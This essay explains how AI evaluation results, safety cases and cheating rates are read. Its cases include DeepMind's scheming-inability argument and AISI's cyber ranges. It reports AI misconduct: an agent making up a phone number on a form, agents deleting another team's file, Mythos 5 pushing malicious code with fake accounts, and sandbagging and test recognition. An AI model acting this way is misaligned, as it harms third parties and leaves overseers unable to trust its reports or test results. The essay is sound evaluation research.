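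Outsiders can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to a note at the top, Anthropic redacted it to keep it from other developers. METR estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but its reasons for attributing most of the speed-up to AI are among the redactions, as Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Readers who rely on that figure have to trust METR's judgement, which METR calls uncertain.

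The access also changed METR's view of an earlier safety claim. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research.

### Longer and more open-ended tasks

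On 20 November 2026, METR replaced its earlier assessment of model capabilities with one based on a broader set of tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original pool. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

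In one of the new tasks, models designed tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers, who scored the designs, considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These tasks are closer to what a researcher does when choosing a question to work on, and a company can't easily train a model on them, because no program can check the answers. For the same reason, the scores depend more on the people who give them. METR's staff may have high standards, and a less demanding employer might have accepted some of the designs.

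Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long criticised how people interpret benchmarks, welcomed the change and said the results didn't surprise him. He thought a fuller understanding would take much more work.

### Publishing an app

Kapoor's own approach is the open-world evaluation. In May 2026, Kapoor and colleagues introduced CRUX, a project to run such tests regularly. The first tested the agent that published an iPhone app. They were more interested in the paperwork than in the programming: certificates, screenshots, a privacy policy on a public web page, and Apple's forms.

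The agent used Claude Opus 4.6 and an open-source program called OpenClaw, which let it control a Mac. After two practice runs that stopped before submission, the researchers started the real test. Within about 45 minutes, the agent built a breathing-exercise app, wrote the privacy policy, filled in the forms and submitted everything to Apple. Apple approved the app ten days later. Development and submission cost $25, and repeatedly checking whether Apple had replied cost about $975.

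People stepped in five times. Four of these interventions were unrelated to the agent's ability, since Apple's rules required a human or OpenClaw had crashed. The fifth came when the agent couldn't find login details it already had. In an automated benchmark, a security prompt that only a human may answer could easily have counted as the agent's failure.

Apple's approval would have been a misleading measure of quality. The app had a sound switch that did nothing, and its App Store screenshot had obvious formatting errors. When Apple's form asked for a phone number, the agent made one up, although it had asked for help with the login details. The researchers found this only by reading the logs. They had told the agent that it was in a test and that avoidable requests for help would count against it, which may have encouraged it to invent the number.

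According to the logs, the agent also handed the status checks to helper agents partway through the wait and began keeping shorter notes, which the researchers hadn't asked it to do. These changes cut its running costs from $35 to $3 an hour.

### The limits of a single run

One success shows that a task is possible, but it is weak evidence of how often an agent would succeed. By the usual 95% standard, one success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%. Apple's reviewers raised no serious objections, so the run also gave no evidence of how the agent would have handled a rejection.

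Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that tests like theirs can't rank models, because results may vary more between runs of the same agent than between different agents. Other researchers can't repeat a run exactly, since websites change and a later agent may find an account of the earlier test online. Experts need a lot of time to judge the result. The logs of a long run can contain hundreds of millions of tokens (words or parts of words), so even a careful reader may miss important behaviour.

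People can also disagree about what a result means. In another test of this kind, a team of Claude agents spent two weeks and about $20,000 writing a C compiler, a program that turns source code into software a computer can run. It compiled the Linux kernel, the core of a major operating system, but the software it produced ran less efficiently than the output of GCC, a standard compiler, even with GCC's optimisations switched off. Enthusiasts saw months of expert work done in days, while critics thought no competent engineer would be satisfied with the compiler. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that testers state beforehand which capability they are measuring and what a success would show, record every human intervention, and publish the logs and costs.

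These tests are best at showing that an agent can do something people thought it couldn't. A failure is much weaker evidence, because a better setup or a larger budget might have produced a success. Kapoor and colleagues therefore regard the tests as an early warning and a complement to benchmarks, which remain better for comparing models and tracking progress over time.

How much a single success matters depends on who might use the capability. A company that wants a dependable app developer would need many more runs and better apps, but a spammer can tolerate failures. At $25 per submission, a spammer would pay about $500 per accepted app even if only one submission in twenty were accepted. There would also be the cost of the setup, which took the researchers about eight hours and can be reused. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about their result four weeks before publishing it.

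## Google DeepMind's argument that a model could not scheme

Failing a test is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability than it may seem. In 2025 Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, or covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. A scheming model might write useful code for a company while secretly weakening the software that monitors the model.

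DeepMind presented this as a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Safety cases are standard in aviation, rail and nuclear energy. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, began sketching them for advanced AI in 2024. That November, it published a template for arguing that a model lacks the ability to carry out cyberattacks.

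### The argument in steps

Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at DeepMind set out the case in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025). *Stealth* is the ability to act without overseers noticing. A model with *situational awareness* knows how developers train, deploy and monitor models, can use those facts to achieve something, and looks for more of them. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

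1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a misaligned model (one whose aims differ from its developer's) would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro performed worse than people on a set of five stealth tests.
3. It also failed a set of eleven tests of situational awareness.
4. A model with such results lacks the abilities described in premise 1.
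5. Therefore, Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, even if it was misaligned.

Since premise 1 requires both abilities, the conclusion follows if the model lacks either one. It would still hold if DeepMind were wrong about stealth but right about the other ability.

DeepMind supported the stealth part of premise 1 by comparing models with employees. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their companies, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to do the same.

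The stealth tests covered hiding traces, getting past a monitoring program, evading oversight, breaking rules as part of a longer plan, and swaying people's decisions. The situational awareness tests mostly measured whether the model would discover a constraint on its work and remove it.

### The external review

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) describes how six outside reviewers assessed the case. Each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, roughly four person-months in all. They worked from published documents, except that DeepMind clarified its main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft.

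The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, which breaks a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. Each reviewer first read the case alone, to avoid groupthink. They then divided up the work of checking the logic, listing ways an AI system could cause severe harm, weighing the evidence and building counter-arguments. Throughout, they looked for *defeaters*, doubts that undermine a step in the argument unless answered. They tried to show that the system was unsafe, because people who write a safety case tend to look for reasons to believe it.

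The reviewers weighed each piece of evidence by asking whether it would be more likely if a claim were true than if it were false. They graded its support for the claim on a five-step scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation.

| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests are a good stand-in for the real ability | Moderate | Weak |
| The model did poorly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
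| The model lacks the ability that matters in deployment | Weak | Weak |

The results therefore give moderate support to a claim about the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weak support to the claim about deployment, which is the one needed for a safety decision. Two members of the team assigned these grades using their own judgement. The reviewers gave no probabilities because the estimates would have been too subjective and many of the tests overlapped.

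### Why the support is weak

The reviewers found that nine of the eleven situational awareness tests measured essentially the same thing, whether the model noticed that it had to change a setting to finish its task. They therefore counted about three distinct tests.

The strength of this evidence depends heavily on how many of the tests are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that a model without situational awareness is three times as likely to fail a given test as a model with it, and that the odds are even before testing. If the model fails eleven independent tests, the odds that it lacks situational awareness rise to 3<sup>11</sup>, or about 177,000 to 1. If the eleven tests amount to only three independent ones, the odds rise to 27 to 1.

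A model can also fail these tests for other reasons, such as giving up too early or using its tools badly. The tests mostly ran in a single session on a Linux computer, so they would have missed any awareness a model builds up over many sessions.

The reviewers thought two of the five stealth tests, on hiding traces and getting past a monitor, provided real evidence for DeepMind's claim. A third added little, because a model could fail it through poor planning. The other two counted weakly against the claim. In one, models swayed people's decisions 35 to 56% of the time without detection, although that may reflect persuasiveness more than stealth.

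A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. DeepMind acknowledged this possibility but did nothing to rule it out. The reviewers saw a circularity, since a model with some awareness of its situation would have both the means and a motive to hide it. More tests don't solve the problem. If a model with the ability has a one in ten chance of deliberately failing every test, then failing them all is at most ten times as likely for a model without the ability. Starting from even odds, no number of failed tests can raise the odds that the model lacks the ability above 10 to 1.

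To sandbag, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have had to recognise the tests and underperform convincingly, and the review contains no evidence that it did. The possibility of sandbagging becomes a stronger objection as models get better at recognising tests. AISI has compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging, which a developer making a similar case today could try.

The last reason is that DeepMind tested only the language model, and other parts of a deployed system can supply what the model lacks. The reviewers described a realistic deployment as having eleven components, including the language model, memory, tools, access controls and human supervisors. A model that couldn't work out where it was running might find the answer in its instructions or in notes from an earlier session. A series of harmless-looking steps, each too small to trigger a monitor, might add up to something harmful even if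 no single step took much stealth.

In an April 2026 experiment, AISI ran an agent built on OpenClaw, the program used in the iPhone app test, inside an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent learned enough from its surroundings to identify the institute by name, infer who one of the human operators was, and reconstruct a timeline of some of the institute's research.

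### Severe harm without stealth

Premise 1 would remain in doubt even if the tests of stealth and situational awareness were perfect. The reviewers looked for cases where people under ordinary oversight had caused great damage without exceptional stealth. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that placed more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

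The CrowdStrike and Knight Capital failures were accidents, so they aren't examples of scheming. They still weaken DeepMind's argument, because reviewers who miss an accidental harmful change could also miss a deliberate one. CrowdStrike is the stronger example. DeepMind's paper did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers set their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion, and Knight Capital lost less than half that. In other work, DeepMind described severe harms as serious enough to "significantly harm humanity", and even CrowdStrike's update might not meet that standard.

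The reviewers also described ways a model could cause severe harm without stealth or situational awareness, though both would help. For instance, an engineer might give a coding agent too much access, and a colleague might approve its change without noticing that it could bring down a cloud service used by hospitals and airlines.

Whether such accidents refute DeepMind's claim depends on the version of the claim. The text of the paper is mostly about severe harm "via scheming", and the abstract describes the models as "almost certainly incapable" of it. In the diagram that summarises the case, the claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The diagram omits the restriction to scheming and the word "almost", much as Workado's advertisement omitted the research abstracts. DeepMind appears to have chosen the broader wording deliberately, assuming that oversight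 would prevent the other kinds of harm, but the tests provide no evidence about how well that oversight works.

### What can be said for DeepMind

DeepMind made its case unusually easy to criticise. It stated its premises, published the tests for others to run, and had already noted ten of the twenty defeaters that the reviewers listed. It warned that the tests might be too hard or too specific, that it had too few human results for a reliable comparison, that AI systems act faster than people can supervise them, and that companies might save money by supervising them less closely. The reviewers praised this openness but pointed out that DeepMind didn't estimate how large these risks were or explain why they were acceptable.

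An inability argument also has an advantage over the alternatives, because testing what a model can do is easier than proving that it has good aims, and if the model can't cause a harm, its aims don't matter.

The reviewers may also have held the case to a standard it was never meant to meet. They judged it as the basis for deploying a model, but couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it that way or intended it only as research. DeepMind cited it in the published description of Gemini 2.5 Pro, yet later described its approach to misalignment as exploratory. If the case was only research, the missing risk targets and hazard logs matter much less, but the finding that the tests were narrow still holds. The reviewers attributed the gaps to the state of the field rather than to DeepMind in particular.

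They also compared DeepMind's argument with safety engineering in other industries, where a system that could cause severe harm typically must have a failure probability of around one in a billion. Showing this through testing alone, at the usual 95% confidence level, would take about three billion trials without a failure. No developer can run that many, so other industries combine tests with evidence about a system's design, how its makers work and how it has performed in service. DeepMind relied almost entirely on tests of the model's behaviour.

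### Why a failed test sets no upper limit

A model's score depends partly on its instructions, tools, computing budget and number of attempts. Let *c* be the best result anyone could get from the model on a task, and *s* the result in a particular test. Provided the score is genuine,

*s* ≤ *c*

If the model passes, *c* is at least as high as the pass mark. If it fails, *s* is below the pass mark, but *c* could be on either side of it. The test therefore gives a lower bound on what the model can do and no upper bound.

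The gap between *s* and *c* can be large. AISI found in 2026 that raising the limit on how much computing power an agent may use changed its measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks it could solve, and how fast AI seemed to be improving. A test with a low limit can make a capable model appear unable to do the task.

To get an upper bound from a failure, a developer needs four further premises:

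- **Good elicitation.** The testers got close to the best result that anyone could get, so *c* is at most *s* plus some known margin.
- **Honest effort.** The model was trying to succeed.
- **A test no harder than the real thing.** Any model able to cause the harm would also have passed the test.
- **No relevant change.** The model, its tools and its permissions stay the same for as long as the claim is supposed to hold.

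The third premise requires tests that are no harder than the harmful act itself, even though a harder test is more impressive to pass. A model that fails a very hard test may still be capable of the act, so DeepMind's worry that its tests were too hard counts against its own conclusion.

Testers also need to give the model enough attempts. If a model fails all twelve attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 22%, by the same 95% standard. A model or an attacker that can keep trying may need only one success.

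A developer could support these premises by letting outside experts try to get better results from the model, training it on the task to see whether its score jumps, and including easier versions of the test. If the model still fails even the easy versions, it probably lacks the ability. The claim would then rest on how hard people had tried to get the model to succeed, as well as on its failures.

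### A network that withstood one model and fell to the next

Even a true claim that a model can't do something stops being useful when a better model replaces the one tested. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives an example. Zero Energy is AISI's hardest *cyber range*, a simulated computer network that testers let a model try to attack. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier range, which imitated a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Zero Energy had been through a security review, and its builders had not deliberately planted a way in.

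OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs and that an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

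AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. These successes therefore don't show that a member of the public could use the model to break into a well-guarded company. Switching off the safeguards was still the right choice for measuring ability, because they could have hidden what a model was able to do.

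Nobody seems to have made an inability claim based on Sol's failures, which served as a comparison for the newer models. DeepMind had expected its own case to hold for up to four months for the immediate successors of the models it tested. METR tested Sol in June 2026, and by 28 September AISI had published a separate test of GPT-6 Astra. A claim like DeepMind's, made about Sol in June, would have covered GPT-6 Astra and would have been wrong.

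The people who build a test can't easily predict how long it will remain unsolved. AISI had expected the Zero Energy test to hold "for a lot longer", Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

### Setting an expiry date

A developer could estimate an expiry date from the rate of progress. Suppose the best model has a time horizon of *H* hours on hacking tasks, and the dangerous ones take a human expert *D* hours. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, the time until a model reaches the dangerous level is

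months left = *d* × log<sub>2</sub>(*D* / *H*)

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI had cut the estimate to 4.7 months by February 2026. If the dangerous tasks were four times as long as those a model could handle, models would reach them in 16 months at the first rate and in about nine at the second. A company that had used the November estimate to set its expiry date would have had to bring it forward by more than half a year.

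Even the second estimate was soon too slow. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 "substantially exceeded" the trend, and that it was unclear whether this was a lasting change or a one-off jump. The formula also needs a value for *H*, which can't be calculated from a simple record of passes and failures. The safest approach is to treat the result as the latest date for retesting, and to test sooner if anything changes.

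DeepMind's four-month limit was a start, but the reviewers objected that it was informal and not tied to any measurable change in the model or its use. They also noted that DeepMind's argument depended on the model lacking certain abilities, some of which the company was trying to improve. A model that plans well and understands what people are thinking is a better assistant, and it may also be better at deceiving them. A new tool or wider permissions could also invalidate the argument, even if the model stayed the same.

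In a follow-up, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tried stricter terms. They adapted DeepMind's case for a fictional robot maker that wants to use Gemini 2.5 to write code for its products. The new case is valid for three months. If the company replaces the model with a newer version, the agent may not add code to the products until the company has rechecked the case.

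The fictional company also relies much less on the model being unable to scheme. Its case is mainly a *control* argument that monitoring, restricted access and a way to shut down affected systems would prevent severe harm even if the model schemed. Barrett and colleagues see good reason to drop the inability argument altogether. They have not yet gathered evidence that the controls work, and one open objection is that an AI may act faster than its overseers can respond.

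Short expiry dates also make outside scrutiny harder. A single round of critical review of DeepMind's case took three months. A safety case with a three-month limit would expire just as such a review finished, unless the reviewers started before the developer deployed the model.

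## Safety scores from fixed scenarios

A developer may argue that a model is safe because it rarely misbehaves, even though it is capable of causing harm. To support this, testers put the model in situations where it could misbehave and count how often it does. The reference set is a list of scenarios, but after release users will put the model in many situations that aren't on the list.

### Gray Swan's cheating rates

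In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its safety tests. One test measures *reward hacking*, in which an AI agent takes a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system without properly doing the job. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

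The test has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times. The score in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. These are five of the 20 models tested:

| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
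| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The ranking is good evidence where the gaps are large. The models faced the same scenarios, which Gray Swan keeps private to keep them out of training data. Gemini 3.8 Flash's average of 62.8% doesn't depend on a few odd scenarios, because it must have cheated in at least 16 of the 25 to score that high. GPT-6.2 Astra could have reached 0.8% by cheating in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the other scenarios. A customer with similar work has good reason to prefer Astra to Flash. The gap between Astra and Sol is too small to support a choice, since a difference of about seven percentage points in a single scenario would account for it.

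The cheating rates are much harder to apply outside the 25 scenarios tested. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) has a headline that describes the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic as much less prone to cheating on complex work, without mentioning the scenarios. Many real tasks offer no shortcut, which would make the real rate lower than the tested one, but others may offer temptations that Gray Swan's researchers didn't think of.

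Published cheating rates vary widely between tests. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) cites two earlier audits, one that found cheating in 0.3% of logs and another in 3.4% of successful attempts. Its own audit of 23 cybersecurity tasks found cheating in 37.1% of successes. The rates differ partly because some are calculated over all logs and others only over successes, and partly because some auditors looked harder than others. NIST cautions that its figures show what its tool detected and are not "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model". UK AISI treats the cheating rates from its automated monitor as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases.

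Other agents can also affect whether an agent cheats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. A company that runs agents in teams therefore can't rely on a cheating rate measured on single agents.

### What a perfect score allows

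Suppose a model doesn't fail at all during testing. If it fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. The next table applies the rule to a model with a million uses a day.

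| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero. But a developer with 1,000 clean trials can't use them to rule out 3,000 failures a day. That many failures may be tolerable if each is a clumsy answer, but not if each is a deleted database.

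The bound also applies only to trials drawn the same way as those in the test. A thousand clean trials of tidying files provide no bound for negotiating contracts.

### Why repeated runs are not new scenarios

A tester with 25 scenarios can get 1,000 trials by running each one 40 times. Suppose the model always cheats in 5% of the situations that arise in use and never in the rest. Even if the tester picks the 25 scenarios at random from all of these situations, there is a 28% chance (0.95<sup>25</sup>) that none of them triggers cheating. All 1,000 runs would then be clean, and the 3/*n* rule would give an upper bound of 0.3% on the cheating rate, although the true rate is 5%.

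Statisticians correct for this with an effective number of trials:

*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*]

Here *k* is the number of runs per scenario, and *ρ* is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. If *ρ* is 0, repeated runs are as informative as new scenarios. If *ρ* is 1, the model always does the same thing in a given scenario, and 1,000 runs spread over 25 scenarios count as 25 trials. If *ρ* is 0.5, they count as about 49 trials, which raises the bound to roughly 6%. Repeated runs are still useful for measuring how often a model fails in a scenario where it sometimes fails.

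Even the corrected bound assumes that the scenarios are a random sample of real use. Gray Swan's researchers wrote theirs, so the bound would cover other scenarios of the kind they write. Extending it to customers' tasks requires a separate argument.

### A test that reached a real software project

In July 2026, UK AISI gave several models a hacking challenge inside a simulated network. It left internet access on so the agents could download tools, and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that its model Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, in nine of its 43 runs.

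In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the model's behaviour severe.

The 21% figure (nine of 43 runs) isn't the rate to expect in ordinary use, because the safeguards were off and, in some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its scope. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them. UK AISI said it could not yet tell how likely such behaviour was in other settings.

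A very large denominator can make failures look rarer than they are. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. That is a rate of about one in 120 million, but in many of those transcripts the model had no access to an outside system. The first stage, which looked for signs of internet access, flagged only 9.2 million of them.

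### What the model did and what it said

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI later replayed the July attack without internet access, using a program that simulated the results of the model's actions. They started from the moment before Mythos 5 submitted its code. They edited the summary of the model's earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

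With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. It still attacked in 3 of 25 runs after the researchers added a section telling it not to.

A test that only asked questions would have made Mythos 5 look much safer than it was. Five other models also often attacked in situations where they said attacking would harm real people. For three of them, this gap between what they said and what they did nearly vanished when the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, so its size depends on the question. Many safety benchmarks can't detect such a gap. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 68% use single, isolated exchanges with a model.

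Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges. Language models simulated everything the agent dealt with, as UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge, and the main reason it gave in its reasoning when it didn't.

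| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
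| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

By the 3/*n* rule, GPT-5.5's 500 clean runs give an upper bound of 0.6%, or 3% if the 100 scenarios are counted as the trials. But GPT-5.5 mostly held back because of practical obstacles, which a more capable model may get past, so its zero has the same weakness as an inability claim. OpenAI's later models did attempt attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Opus 5.5's zero is more reassuring on this point because the model mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope.

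### When a model recognises the test

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did far better on these scenarios, but they were also far better at recognising them as *alignment evaluations*. These test whether a model behaves as its developer intends, including when it could get away with doing otherwise. Mythos 5 suggested it might be in such an evaluation in only 2% of runs, while the later models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore couldn't tell whether those models had become better behaved or better at spotting the test. Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

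This means the score may hold only in situations that look like a test. If the model thinks its targets are simulated, it may attack them more readily than it would attack real ones, and the test will overstate the danger. If it thinks someone is checking its behaviour, it may be more careful than usual, and the test will understate the danger.

GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% figure may be too high. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise testers to take bad behaviour in simulations seriously. In July, Mythos 5 had wrongly described a real maintainer as simulated and attacked anyway.

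The problem has grown with newer models. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), AISI reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If a model voices this suspicion in 960 of 1,000 clean runs, only the other 40 show how it behaves when it doesn't. The 3/*n* rule gives a bound of 7.5% for those 40 runs and 0.3% for all 1,000.

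A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test and misbehaves 10% of the time otherwise. If it suspected a test in 96% of test runs but only 1% of real uses, its measured rate of misbehavior would be 0.4%, while its rate in real use would be 9.9%.

The 96% figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 is like this. A model can consider that it might be in a test without concluding that it is, and even a model that is sure may not act differently. Mythos 5.2 was also right to wonder, since it was being tested. If it wondered just as often in ordinary use, the test would be representative in this respect. The known evidence suggests that models wonder less often in ordinary use, but it comes from a different developer. Järviniemi and colleagues note that OpenAI found models suspecting a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic.

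Given this figure, good behaviour in that test is weak evidence of good behaviour when the model suspects nothing. Bad behaviour is more informative, because a model that suspects a test has a reason not to attack.

### From a score to risk after release

Yu and colleagues propose a way to translate a safety score into an estimate of harm:

expected harm = failure rate on the benchmark × how often such situations arise × severity

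Most benchmarks measure only the first factor. To show the effect of the second, Yu and colleagues took the refusal rates of Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model, on four kinds of harmful request. They combined these rates with each kind's share of WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot exchanges.

| Kind of request | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Requests of this kind not refused, per million of all requests |
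|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,500 |

The refusal rates for violence and sexual content differ by about four points, but their values in the last column differ almost tenfold. These estimates are rough, because WildChat's users may not be typical and their requests may be milder than the benchmark's. The last column also doesn't account for severity. One answer that helps an extremist could do more harm than thousands of sexual stories.

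Severity is the hardest factor to estimate. For a platform with 1,000 daily users, Yu and colleagues estimated the yearly cost of copyright lawsuits by multiplying five numbers:

- a 0.6% failure rate for GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model
- a 1% share of requests that try to get around a model's safeguards
- a 0.2% chance that an infringement leads to a lawsuit
- 3.65 million requests a year
- a typical award of $31,591

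The product is about $14,000, which they round to $10,000. But the award figure is an average on a logarithmic scale, which gives little weight to rare, huge awards, and an expected cost needs the ordinary average. If the logarithms of the awards follow a bell curve with the spread that Yu and colleagues report, the ordinary average is about 13 times higher, and the expected cost rises to roughly $180,000. They offer the calculation as an illustration, and it is a good one, because the choice of average award changes the answer more than most improvements in the benchmark score would.

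Two models with the same score can also pose very different total risks. In a test of replies to teenagers about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave replies below the "good" standard 12.5% of the time. Yu and colleagues estimated the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol to be about 14 times that from Claude Sonnet 5, mainly because they put its platform's share of use at 59% and Claude's at 3%. Estimates of total harm can help a health authority decide where to intervene first, but the rate per conversation is more relevant to a parent choosing a chatbot for one child.

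The same method converts Gray Swan's rates into daily counts. If 1% of a million daily tasks offered temptations like those in the 25 scenarios, a model with GPT-6.2 Astra's rate would cheat 80 times a day and one with Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate 6,280 times. Nobody has measured the true share, which would differ between a coding firm and a travel agency. The Decoder reports AISI's warning that the consequences of cheating could grow as models become more capable, even if the rate stays the same.

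Multiplying a benchmark score can't account for a kind of failure that the benchmark omits. Yu and colleagues found that 81% of the benchmarks they reviewed test only risks their designers defined in advance. Scores for defences tested against a fixed list of attacks have the same limitation, because an attacker can use one that isn't on the list.

User reports suggest what a test of cheating might leave out. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. An automated classifier labelled 6% of them as reward hacking, 43% as overeagerness and 17% as destructive actions. Nobody has verified the complaints, and they can't be turned into rates without knowing how many tasks the agents completed. The categories also overlap with Gray Swan's broader definition of cheating, which covers the agent that deleted another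 team's file.

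## Reporting the scope of a result

A safety score that leaves out a kind of failure is less misleading when its authors say what they left out. Researchers and regulators have proposed several ways to keep such caveats with a score, which prevent different misreadings and have different drawbacks.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

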